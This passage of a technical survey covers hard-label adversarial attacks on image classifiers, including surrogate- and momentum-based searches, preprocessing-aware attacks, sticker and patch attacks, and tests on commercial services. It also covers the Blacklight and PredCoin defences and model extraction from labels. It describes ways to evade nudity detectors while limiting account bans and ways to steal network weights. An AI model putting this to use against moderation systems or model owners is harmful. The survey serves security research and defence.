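An attacker can also take a direction from a surrogate, a second model that does a similar job and is fully under their control. They can calculate the surrogate's gradients without querying the target. Different networks often share weaknesses, so a direction that fools the surrogate may also lead quickly to the target's boundary. Park, Miller and McLaughlin's *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) makes several slightly altered copies of the photograph and calculates a surrogate gradient for each. It keeps the gradient that brings the current adversarial example closest to the original while the target's label stays wrong.

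PARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, uses the surrogate in every round. The attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray and calculates which way to turn the ray to bring that boundary closer. The attacker then adds this direction to a set of random ones and measures on the target how much each one changes the distance to the boundary. If the surrogate's direction hardly changes that distance, it gets little weight, so the main harm from a poor surrogate is a few wasted queries.

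The method without a surrogate is called ARS-OPT. It adds momentum, a running record of past moves, to Sign-OPT. It estimates the slope at a direction between the current one and the one the momentum leads to. For an idealised version, Xu and colleagues proved that the gap to the best distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and bowl-shaped, but a real network's g may have several low points.

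### Recent untargeted results

Xu and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, Inception-v4 and the newer Swin Transformer. The table gives the average straight-line distance after 2,000 and 10,000 queries. A smaller distance is better. "ARS-OPT-S" is ARS-OPT with random steps from the 56 × 56 set.

| Untargeted attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
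|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| GeoDA | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

At PARS-OPT's final distances, the typical change is about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice. Momentum contributes less to this result than the paper's emphasis suggests. It clearly helped on Swin, but on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly ahead of plain Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries and slightly behind it after 10,000. QEBA, which is five years older, beat ARS-OPT-S there at both query limits.

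Results depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. With only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, PARS-OPT's distance on Swin was 29.3 after 2,000 queries. Adding a second surrogate with a design closer to Swin's reduced it to 12.7.

The same researchers attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and counted an attack as successful if the typical change was below about 8 brightness levels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

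Liu and colleagues studied much smaller budgets. They attacked ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs and allowed a maximum change of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. DPAttack's figures include the queries it uses to choose its block size for each image.

| Query limit (untargeted) | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
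| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the highest limit, DPAttack's median was 39 queries, compared with 102 for ADBA and 263 for RayS. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million is not directly comparable, since that attack kept going until the change could shrink no further, but a patient attacker no longer needs anything like it. (How far such figures carry over to commercial services is a matter for the next section.)

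HopSkipJump's figures in this table look too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median maximum change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, also on ResNet-50, so well over half their images would have stayed within a limit of 0.05, compared with 21% in the newer test. Different photographs, training runs or settings might explain part of the gap, and HopSkipJump has separate versions for the two distance measures. DPAttack's lead over RayS and ADBA is easier to trust because all three search in the same way and reach 100%.

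### Recent targeted results

Targeted attacks still need thousands of queries. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, the average distance after 2,000 queries was 79 for HopSkipJump, 59 for ARS-OPT-S and 44 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. After 20,000 queries, it was 19.5 for HopSkipJump, 7.4 for ARS-OPT-S and 12.3 for PARS-OPT, so the surrogates helped early on but led to a worse result than ARS-OPT-S by the end. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's list. Because the list often puts similar classes, such as dog breeds, next to each other, a randomly chosen target would probably have been harder.

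The difficulty for RayS and related attacks is finding any direction that leads to the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet by comparing the original image with a second picture. It moved each of the original's pixel values up if the second picture's value was higher and down if it was lower, all by the same distance. Only 0.5% of these directions ever reached the target class when the second picture was unrelated, compared with 10% when it came from the target class.

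GuidedRay begins with at least one picture of the target class. The attacker rotates it, crops it, adds noise or alters its colours, then converts the result into a direction that moves each pixel value up or down, and tests it with a single query. The attacker repeats this with new variations until one produces the target label, then bisects to find the boundary and reverses blocks of the direction as in RayS. The variations need to differ, because similar directions tend to fail together. In a test on small colour photographs, sets of 200 very similar directions contained a working one 73% of the time, and more varied sets 98%.

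The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen targets. The classifier was DenseNet-121, and the maximum change was 0.2.

| Targeted attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, one target picture | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, 30 target pictures | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

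Given one target picture, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42% of photographs even with 10,000 queries, so its 40.2% is close to the most it could achieve. Extra target pictures help because they give the attacker more directions to try, and they are easy to get for a class such as "cat". HopSkipJump had only one target picture, so the third row is the fair comparison.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the single-query test accepted 47% of directions made from unaltered target pictures on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 10% of such directions reach the target at any distance. The success rates in the table don't depend on the 47% figure.

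A maximum change of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels, which would often be visible. In the untargeted tests, the limit was 0.03, or about 8 levels, and RayS and GuidedRay both succeeded on more than 93% of photographs within 5,000 queries. The targeted attack succeeded less than half as often, even though its limit was more than six times as large.

On small images, the targeted attack also worked with changes that are hard to see. With a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and on 30% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The model's training made a larger difference than the choice of attack. When the CIFAR-10 classifier had been trained on adversarial examples, GuidedRay's success rate fell from 81% to 5.7%, and no other attack tested got above 1.3%.

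## How well do these attacks work on real deployed systems?

In most of the experiments in the last section, researchers fed pictures straight into a research network that accepted any pixel value and answered every query. A deployed classifier usually shrinks or compresses a picture before classifying it and accepts only whole-number pixel values, and its owner may ban suspicious users. Attacks have still worked under these conditions, but they generally needed larger changes to the picture. Researchers have tested attacks on far fewer commercial systems than research models.

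### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most image classifiers take pictures of one fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so a service must first shrink or crop each upload. The simplest way to shrink a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph is to keep about one pixel in 21 and drop the rest. If an attacker alters only dropped pixels, the classifier receives the same picture and gives the same label, so the attacker has wasted a query. JPEG compression can also cancel small changes because it rounds off fine detail.

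Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this preprocessing hinders an attacker. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA against a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet photographs, and tuned each attack's settings. The table gives average straight-line distances for untargeted HopSkipJump. The typical change is the unaware attacker's distance spread over all the values in the picture, assuming 224 × 224 pixels for the last two rows.

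| Preprocessing | Distance, attacker unaware of it | Typical change, in brightness levels | Distance, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.4 | – |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 × 1,024, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 × 1,024, blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
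| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

An attacker who knows how the service shrinks pictures can attack a shrunken copy of the photograph, then calculate the smallest change to the full-size version that shrinks to the same result. If the service crops pictures, the attacker leaves the border unchanged. If it uses rounding or compression, the attacker applies the same step to each query before sending it, and so knows what the classifier will receive.

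People would hardly notice the rise from 3.6 to 16.5, because the larger photograph has 21 times as many values and the typical change to each is still 2.4 levels. The unaware attacker has needlessly altered 20 out of every 21 pixels. Rounding and compression are a greater obstacle, since they more than double the typical change. Oddly, the aware attacker did better against JPEG than against no preprocessing, perhaps because heavily compressed photographs lie closer to a decision boundary to begin with.

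Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their results support this for shrinking but not for cropping. When the service shrank images by keeping single pixels, Sign-OPT, the weakest of the attacks, reached a distance of 5.8 (lower is better) with knowledge of the preprocessing, while HopSkipJump, the strongest in untargeted tests, reached 16.5 without it. When the service cropped images, Sign-OPT with that knowledge reached 5.8 and HopSkipJump without it reached 4.2.

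An attacker can work out the preprocessing from labels. They start with two pictures that get different labels and bisect between them until the pair differs by one level in one pixel but still gets different labels. Almost any further change that reaches the classifier is likely to give both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and alters both pictures in ways that this step would cancel. If both pictures keep their labels after several such alterations, the guess is probably right.

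Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify how models on Hugging Face preprocess images. The site hosts models and publishes most of their settings, so they could check their answers. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop and 70 to identify a JPEG quality. Identifying the resizing took about 49 queries when they considered only common sizes, and 632 when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker only has to identify these steps once for each service.

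Knowing the preprocessing helps less when a service combines several steps. In one targeted test of QEBA, the service shrank the photograph, cropped it and compressed it at quality 60. The average distance was 283 (a typical change of about 41 levels) for the attacker unaware of the preprocessing and 154 (about 22 levels) for the one who knew it. Without preprocessing, QEBA's typical change was about 13 levels. Attacks that use scores also struggle with compression. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared several of these attacks on surviving compression, escaping detection and staying hard to see, and found that they achieved some of these goals but did worse on others as a result.

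### Whole-number pixels

With ordinary image files, bisection runs out of brightness levels after eight halvings, as it did on the digit chip. Suppose the two-pixel camera also accepts only whole-number levels, X and Y, from 0 to 255, and labels a picture bright when X + 2Y is above 306 (1.2 × 255). Using bisection, the attacker finds that the label changes between Y = 153 and Y = 154 when X is 0, and between Y = 25 and Y = 26 when X is 255. These results imply that the second pixel counts between 1.98 and 2.01 times as much as the first, whereas finer inputs would give the ratio almost exactly.

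A photograph gives the attacker more options, because they can vary how many pixels they change as well as how much they change each one. But pixel values are still whole numbers, so attacks such as RayS can't detect that a new direction is better unless it reduces the maximum change to any pixel by at least one level.

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked an unnamed commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had marked as unsuitable. The RayS attack needed 225 queries to reduce the median maximum pixel change to 32 levels, which was still noticeable. Against a ResNet-50 research model that accepted finer inputs, it had reached 8 levels in 328 queries.

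Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding is probably the reason for the difference. There may be other reasons, because the detector does a different task and may preprocess its pictures in unknown ways. The attack took a few hundred queries in research, but the change it made to the picture was four times as large on the commercial system.

### Stickers, patches and cameras

An attacker who can reach a classifier only through its camera has to alter a real object instead of setting pixel values, and the alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A microphone poses a similar problem, because echoes and background noise alter every sound it picks up.

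*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) describes a label-only attack that produces stickers for traffic signs. The attacker takes a photograph of a sign, pastes part of another sign onto it, and simulates many views of the result by changing the angle and lighting. They submit all these views to the classifier and count how many get the target label. They then shrink the altered area and adjust its colours, keeping the count as high as they can.

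Counting successes across simulated views also makes hard labels easier to work with. A single label either changes or doesn't, but the number of successes in 100 views can rise from 60 to 63, so the attacker can see that an adjustment helped. But each adjustment takes many queries.

Feng and colleagues tested GRAPHITE on a small research model that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They attacked all 1,806 combinations of a real sign and a wrong target. On average, the attack used 126,000 queries, altered 17% of the picture and worked in 78% of the simulated views. When they did not require the attack to work from many views, it succeeded on 92% of the combinations with an average of 566 queries. So the original attack used most of its queries to make the sticker work from different views.

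The researchers also put stickers on real objects and took 420 test photographs. One attack, with "speed limit 30 km/h" as its target, worked in 201 of 210 photographs. A sticker designed from labels alone can therefore work through a camera, but the attacker still had to submit digital pictures while designing it. Photographing each simulated view instead, at one a second, would take 35 hours for 126,000 queries. The tests also used a single classifier, while a car may combine several sensors and many frames of video.

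A GRAPHITE sticker is made for one sign. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) presents HardBeat, a method for finding a patch that works on most pictures of a class, including ones the attacker has never seen. HardBeat pastes a patch onto a set of pictures and counts how many get the target label. It tries random changes to the patch to estimate how to improve it, much as HopSkipJump does, but gives more weight to pictures on which the patch doesn't yet work. It also saves earlier patches that worked well and sometimes restarts from a blend of two of them.

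Tao and colleagues tested HardBeat on Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, two services that let customers train their own classifiers. They trained a classifier on each service to read digits from photographs of house numbers, then attacked it using only the labels it returned. With 10 pictures and 240 queries, their patches covered just under 5% of the picture and fooled the classifiers 74% of the time on both services. A version of HopSkipJump that they adapted for patches succeeded 60% of the time on Azure and 53% on Clarifai.

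Those averages cover ten combinations of digits on each service, which were probably easier than most. On a research model with the same kind of pictures, HardBeat had 50,000 queries for each of the 90 possible combinations, but its success rate passed 70% on only 14 of them. Tao and colleagues also added the patches digitally, so the tests don't show that a printed patch would work.

### Tests on commercial services

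Earlier label-only tests on commercial services were small. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the researchers who tried the Boundary Attack and QEBA on such services used only 3 to 5 pictures each, because every query cost money. Three tests from 2025 involved better-known services, but the attackers used more than labels:

- *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. It lowered the confidence score of the correct class, sometimes to zero, with a small number of queries. The attacker could see the scores.
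- *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 pictures against Baidu's image recognition service. The goal was to change the top three categories. The attack started from changes that its designers had calculated with full access to another model, and many pictures fooled Baidu's service before the queries ran out.
- *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested pictures prepared entirely on other models against Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The services labelled an average of 60% of the unaltered pictures correctly. An attack from 2023 reduced this to 23%, and the paper's new method reduced it further.

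The Chinese services got four in ten pictures wrong before any attack. The older attack cut their accuracy to 23%, so it spoiled about 62% of the answers that had been correct. Attacks of this kind can prepare a picture without querying the service, so limits on queries do little against them. We can't infer much from their results about label-only searches, which depend on the service's answers.

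A search that depends on the service's answers has to stay within its rate limits. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists several. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 queries a minute on its free plan and 10 a second by default on its paid plans. Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for tasks such as finding faces, and Face++, another face recognition service, allowed about 3 a second on its basic paid plan. At 10 a second, a search with 10,000 queries takes 17 minutes and one with 126,000 takes three and a half hours. On Azure's free plan, the longer search would take more than four days, and only a limit that slow would deter a patient attacker.

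### When some answers cost more than others

On a photo-sharing site, a query is an upload. If the site's classifier accepts a picture, the site posts it and the attacker has lost nothing. If the classifier flags the picture as forbidden, the site may record a violation, and enough violations will lead it to suspend the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring an attack by its total cost:

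total cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

Existing attacks get many of their queries flagged because they work close to the decision boundary, where about half of all pictures fall on the flagged side. In tests on ResNet-50, which treated the original class as forbidden content, 54% of HopSkipJump's queries were flagged when the goal was a small straight-line distance from the original picture. The figure was 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

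Their paper's title comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Bisection needs the fewest drops but may break several eggs. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In an attack, a flagged query corresponds to a broken egg, so an attacker with few accounts may prefer to approach the boundary slowly from the permitted side. With 256 levels, bisection takes eight queries, about four of which are flagged. Going level by level takes up to 255 queries, but only one is flagged.

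Debenedetti and colleagues modified RayS along these lines and ran it on the commercial detector. It reached the same 32-level change with 79 flagged queries instead of 172, though the total number of queries rose from 225 to 311. Under rules Meta published in 2023, an account couldn't post for a day after seven violations. At seven violations per account, the modified attack would use up 12 accounts and the original 25. These account numbers are calculated, since the detector was a paid service that expected such pictures and didn't punish anyone for sending them.

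The trade-off between flagged and total queries is much worse for attacks that minimise straight-line distance. The modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of less than two, but increased total queries by a factor of at least 350. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that accepted uploads also use up an attacker's resources. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million accepted ones might lose 10 accounts to bans, but would need about 400 to stay within the daily limit.

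Their method accounts for the harm that both flagged and accepted queries do to the attacker. If a flagged query does nine times as much harm as an accepted one, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the permitted side of the remaining gap to the flagged side, instead of the midpoint. If both do equal harm, the method is ordinary bisection. In tests on research models, it improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%. How much it would help on a real site depends on how the site punishes violations, and sites publish little about that.

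### Monitoring for similar queries

A site can also look for attacks among the pictures it accepts. Someone searching for an adversarial example has to try many versions of one picture, while honest users rarely send thousands of near-copies. Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight* (2022), built a monitor that stores a short fingerprint of each query and compares every new query with all the stored ones. It ignores which account sent them, because an attacker may have many accounts. For each picture, the monitor does the following:

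1. It adds a secret random pattern and rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger photographs). A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It hashes each run, turning it into a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the run changes.
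4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, it rejects the picture.

Changing one pixel value affects only the runs that contain it, so near-copies share most of their hashes, while different photographs share almost none. The hashes also make the comparison fast. Checking a small picture against a million earlier queries took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds to run.

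Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks, six of which used only labels. It detected every attack on all four image collections. On ImageNet, it usually did so within the first 8 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 42 on average, and it caught at least 95% of each attack's queries. When it rejected those queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded 99% of the time, using about 12,400 queries on average.

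Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet pictures. The rate averaged the same for Flickr photographs that shared a search term, and was 1.74% for frames from the same collection of videos. These rates are low, but at 0.37%, Facebook's moderation systems, which Li and colleagues say process about 300 million images a day, would wrongly flag about 1.1 million of them. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before the Flickr and video tests, so Blacklight would need a separate rule for identical files on a site where thousands of people post the same image.

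Attackers have since found ways to evade Blacklight, as Tao and colleagues report.

A chip in a customer's hands would need its own monitor. A query's fingerprint takes about 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them need roughly 2 gigabytes, which is little for a server but a lot for a small device. A chip could keep only the last thousand, in 1.6 megabytes, but it would then miss any similarity to older queries.

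### Randomised answers

An owner can instead make the answers near the boundary unreliable. *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) added a small second network that uses the classifier's three highest probabilities to predict whether a query is probing the boundary. If it flags the query, the system tosses a coin to decide whether to return the usual label or the runner-up.

Randomly swapping labels interferes with attacks such as HopSkipJump, which use labels to decide which random steps to reverse. If the system swaps half the labels at random, the attacker reverses the right steps as often as the wrong ones, and the average of all the steps carries almost no information about the boundary.

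In tests on ImageNet with 50,000 queries, the PredCoin defence raised HopSkipJump's median distance from 0.84 to 7.2 and Sign-OPT's from 0.91 to 9.2. HopSkipJump was still improving against PredCoin, as its median had fallen from 8.4 after 30,000 queries. A distance of 7.2 is a typical change of only about 5 levels, which many people would miss. PredCoin gave clearer protection when HopSkipJump minimised the maximum change, raising the median from about 1.5 levels to 31.

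This protection gives honest users more wrong answers. PredCoin reduced accuracy by 0.17 percentage points on handwritten digits, 0.36 on traffic signs and 1.16 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 6.31 points from 73%, or about one more wrong answer for every 16 photographs. The second network receives only probabilities, so it can flag an honest user's photograph as an attack if the photograph is hard to classify. The owner of the wolf photograph, which scored 54.8% for wolf and 44.9% for husky, might get "wolf" one day and "husky" the next.

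PredCoin doesn't need to store past queries, which makes it easier to fit into a chip than Blacklight. But it needs the probabilities, which a circuit that only compares logits never computes. Adding a little random noise to each input works without them. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which such noise hindered all the decision-based attacks of the time.

The HopSkipJump paper suggests another defense, which is to answer "unknown" whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Guo and colleagues note that this works against targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. It does at least tell honest users that the classifier is unsure, whereas PredCoin might give them the wrong label.

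## Can the model be copied from its labels?

To copy a classifier, an attacker can train a new model to give the same labels or try to calculate the original's parameters. Training works under ordinary conditions and produces a model that agrees with the original on most inputs of the kind the attacker tried, but may differ on others. Calculating the parameters gives a nearly exact copy. In 2026, researchers did this for small trained networks, using only labels, but their methods need conditions that few deployed chips meet.

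### Training a lookalike

An attacker can make a lookalike of the wolf, husky and cat classifier by gathering animal photographs, querying the classifier with each one, and training a new network on the labels it returns. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, the network's design or unusually precise inputs. The attacker can then use the lookalike as a surrogate to search for adversarial examples.

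Copying from scores takes fewer queries than copying from labels, because scores also show how close the other classes came. The difference is especially large for simple classifiers. In the two-pixel camera, ln(P(bright)/P(dark)) = x + 2y − 1.2. An attacker who sees probabilities gets one equation per query, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find both weights and the threshold. With labels alone, the attack took 43 queries and left the scale of the logits unknown.

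Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, solved equations of this kind to copy models on Amazon's machine learning service. Copying a digit classifier took 650 queries. They also tried to copy models using only labels. Their best method trained a copy, queried the original on the inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence, and trained the copy again. It needed about 100 queries per parameter to make copies of small neural networks that agreed with the originals about 99% of the time.

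Later attacks copied larger image classifiers. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) used a second network to generate the query images. The target's labels provide no gradients for training this network, so the attack used the copy's gradients instead. It worked on a task with 100 classes. Withholding scores still makes copies less accurate, as *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) found by comparing copies trained only on the top label with copies trained on all the probabilities.

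### Guessing the architecture

A lookalike can have a different architecture from the original, meaning a different number, size or type of layers. An attacker who wants the original's parameters has to know its architecture, and labels can also help the attacker work that out.

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2018), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of small digit classifiers with different designs, then trained another model to guess a classifier's design from its answers. For cases where only labels were available, they made pictures whose labels depended on the design. Networks with a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, would tend to label such a picture as one digit, while networks without one would tend to label it as another.

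This identifies a likely design among those the attacker has already considered. Recovering the parameters requires knowing the exact number of neurons in every layer, so the attacker might have to try several designs.

### Bends in the decision boundary

A neural network's layers consist of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds a constant called a bias. In a ReLU network, a neuron between the input and the logits passes on the result if it is positive, in which case the neuron is "on". Otherwise it is "off" and passes on zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the logits change at a constant rate in any given direction and the decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches.

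Suppose the two-pixel camera now has a third label, "glare", and three neurons. The first two output x and y, and the third outputs 2x − y − 0.4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let s be x + 2y plus the third neuron's output. The logits are 1.2 for dark, s for bright and 2s − 2.2 for glare, so the camera outputs "dark" when s is below 1.2, "bright" when s is between 1.2 and 2.2, and "glare" when s is above 2.2.

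This map shows the labels of 200 pictures. The first pixel, x, gets brighter from left to right, and the second, y, gets brighter from bottom to top. A # marks a dark picture, a dot marks a bright one and an O marks glare.

```
......OOOOOOOOOOOOOO
..........OOOOOOOOOO
............OOOOOOOO
.............OOOOOOO
##............OOOOOO
######........OOOOOO
########.......OOOOO
#########.......OOOO
##########......OOOO
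##########.......OOO
```

The edge of the dark region slopes gently down from the left, then steepens at (0.4, 0.4). The edge of the glare region does the same at (0.6, 0.8). To the left of these bends, the third neuron is off and the edges follow x + 2y = 1.2 and x + 2y = 2.2. To the right, the neuron is on and the edges follow 3x + y = 1.6 and 3x + y = 2.6.

An attacker can use labels to find the bend in the dark region's boundary. They bisect to find two boundary points, such as (0.1, 0.55) and (0.2, 0.5), and extend the line through them. At (0.3, 0.45) the line is still on the boundary, but at (0.5, 0.35) it is well inside the bright region. The attacker then finds two points on the new stretch of boundary, such as (0.45, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.1), and calculates that the two stretches meet at (0.4, 0.4).

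The third neuron switches at that point, but many lines pass through a single point. The bend at (0.6, 0.8) gives a second point, and the only line through both is 2x − y − 0.4 = 0. This gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because doubling the neuron's weights and bias has no effect if the next layer halves the weight it gives to that neuron. The sign does matter in general, and the bends don't reveal it, because a neuron that is active to the right of the line would put them in the same places as one that is active to the left.

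With 784 pixels, a first-layer neuron switches on a surface of 783 dimensions, and a bend is a flat region of 782 dimensions. One bend determines the neuron's surface except for its rotation around the bend, and another bend from the same neuron normally determines the rotation. The attacker finds each bend's position and orientation by measuring the boundary's slope on both sides of it. To measure a slope, they step slightly off the boundary and, for each pixel in turn, use bisection to find how much that pixel alone must change to return to the boundary.

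Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any picture and attack the next layer in the same way. The surface on which a deeper neuron switches is flat in terms of the previous layer's outputs, although it looks crooked from the input. A deeper neuron usually takes more bends to recover, because when a neuron in the previous layer is off at a particular bend, it outputs zero, and the attacker can't learn the weight attached to it from that bend.

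### From four neurons to a thousand

Researchers had already recovered weights from logits, and several of them described returning only hard labels as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) that weights could also be recovered from hard labels, at least in tiny networks with two classes.

Their attack measures the slope of many flat stretches of the boundary instead of looking for bends. The slope of each stretch depends on the weights of the neurons that are active there. If the attacker knew which neurons were active, they could solve for the weights. They don't, so they try many combinations of active neurons and reject the resulting models that fit the data badly.

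The number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output. For four neurons in one hidden layer, that is about 8 million steps. For 16 neurons, it is more than 10^83. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore stopped at four hidden neurons. One of their networks had about 100,000 parameters, but nearly all of these were weights between its 25,120 inputs and its four neurons. They also attacked trained classifiers with two hidden neurons. Copying a classifier that tells two handwritten digits apart took about 1.1 to 1.3 million queries, and copying one that tells two kinds of small colour photograph apart took 4 to 5 million.

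*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method based on bends. The method works with any number of classes and runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons. The paper also gave a way to determine each neuron's sign without trying every combination of signs.

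To find the sign, the attacker starts at a point where the neuron bends the decision boundary and follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. The next bend usually comes sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because that neuron's output changes along the way and adds to the changes in later layers.

A single comparison is often wrong. Carlini and colleagues estimated that later neurons would change about 1.4 times as fast on the "on" side, but measured an average of about 1.2. So the attacker repeats the comparison at many bends and takes a majority vote. About 100 comparisons are enough for 99% confidence if each is right 65% of the time, but about 1,000 are needed if each is right 55% of the time.

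They tested the method on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. It classified 52% of test pictures correctly, which is typical for such a simple design. They report extracting all of its parameters, but they used their full access to the network in several ways:

- They calculated the boundary's slopes directly instead of finding them by bisection.
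- They skipped the work of sorting bends by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks.
- They assumed a perfect copy of all earlier layers when attacking each new one.
- They gave the sign test known switching points and boundary slopes.

With these shortcuts, finding the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine and finding the signs took 8.5 hours. The experiment shows that the main steps work on a network of this size, but not that an attacker with only labels could have carried them out from start to finish.

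### Neurons that almost never switch

The method needs at least two bends from every neuron. In the camera, the neurons that pass on x and y never cause a bend, because a real pixel can't have negative brightness and so these neurons never switch off.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that neurons that rarely or never switch between on and off undermine the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. They distinguish dead neurons, which are always or almost always off, from persistent neurons, which are always or almost always on. An attacker can safely ignore a dead neuron because it passes on zero. A persistent neuron affects every later layer, so leaving it out causes errors that grow as the attack continues.

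Researchers trained networks with 20 layers and up to 256 neurons per layer on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neurons that switched most rarely, and found that the chance of seeing one switch fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was proportional to the chance that two random inputs put it in different states. For a neuron that is off for one input in a billion, about one pair of inputs in 500 million does this.

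Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't help shape the boundary, but they considered such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks. The disagreement is about how often neurons switch in real networks. If every neuron switches reasonably often, the attack takes polynomial time. But if some neurons switch exponentially less often as networks get deeper, finding their bends takes exponentially many queries.

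Ito and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer could calculate the same values directly from those inputs. The attacker recovers this combined effect from bends in the next layer. The copy gives the same answers as long as the persistent neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off.

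The objection matters most for deep networks. When the same researchers later attacked networks with four and six hidden layers, they found no persistent neurons.

### Sorting the bends

Before combining bends, the attacker has to work out which ones belong to the same neuron. Two bends from the same neuron fit on one flat surface. Carlini and colleagues check bends in pairs with a slow calculation, and deeper layers can require millions of bends.

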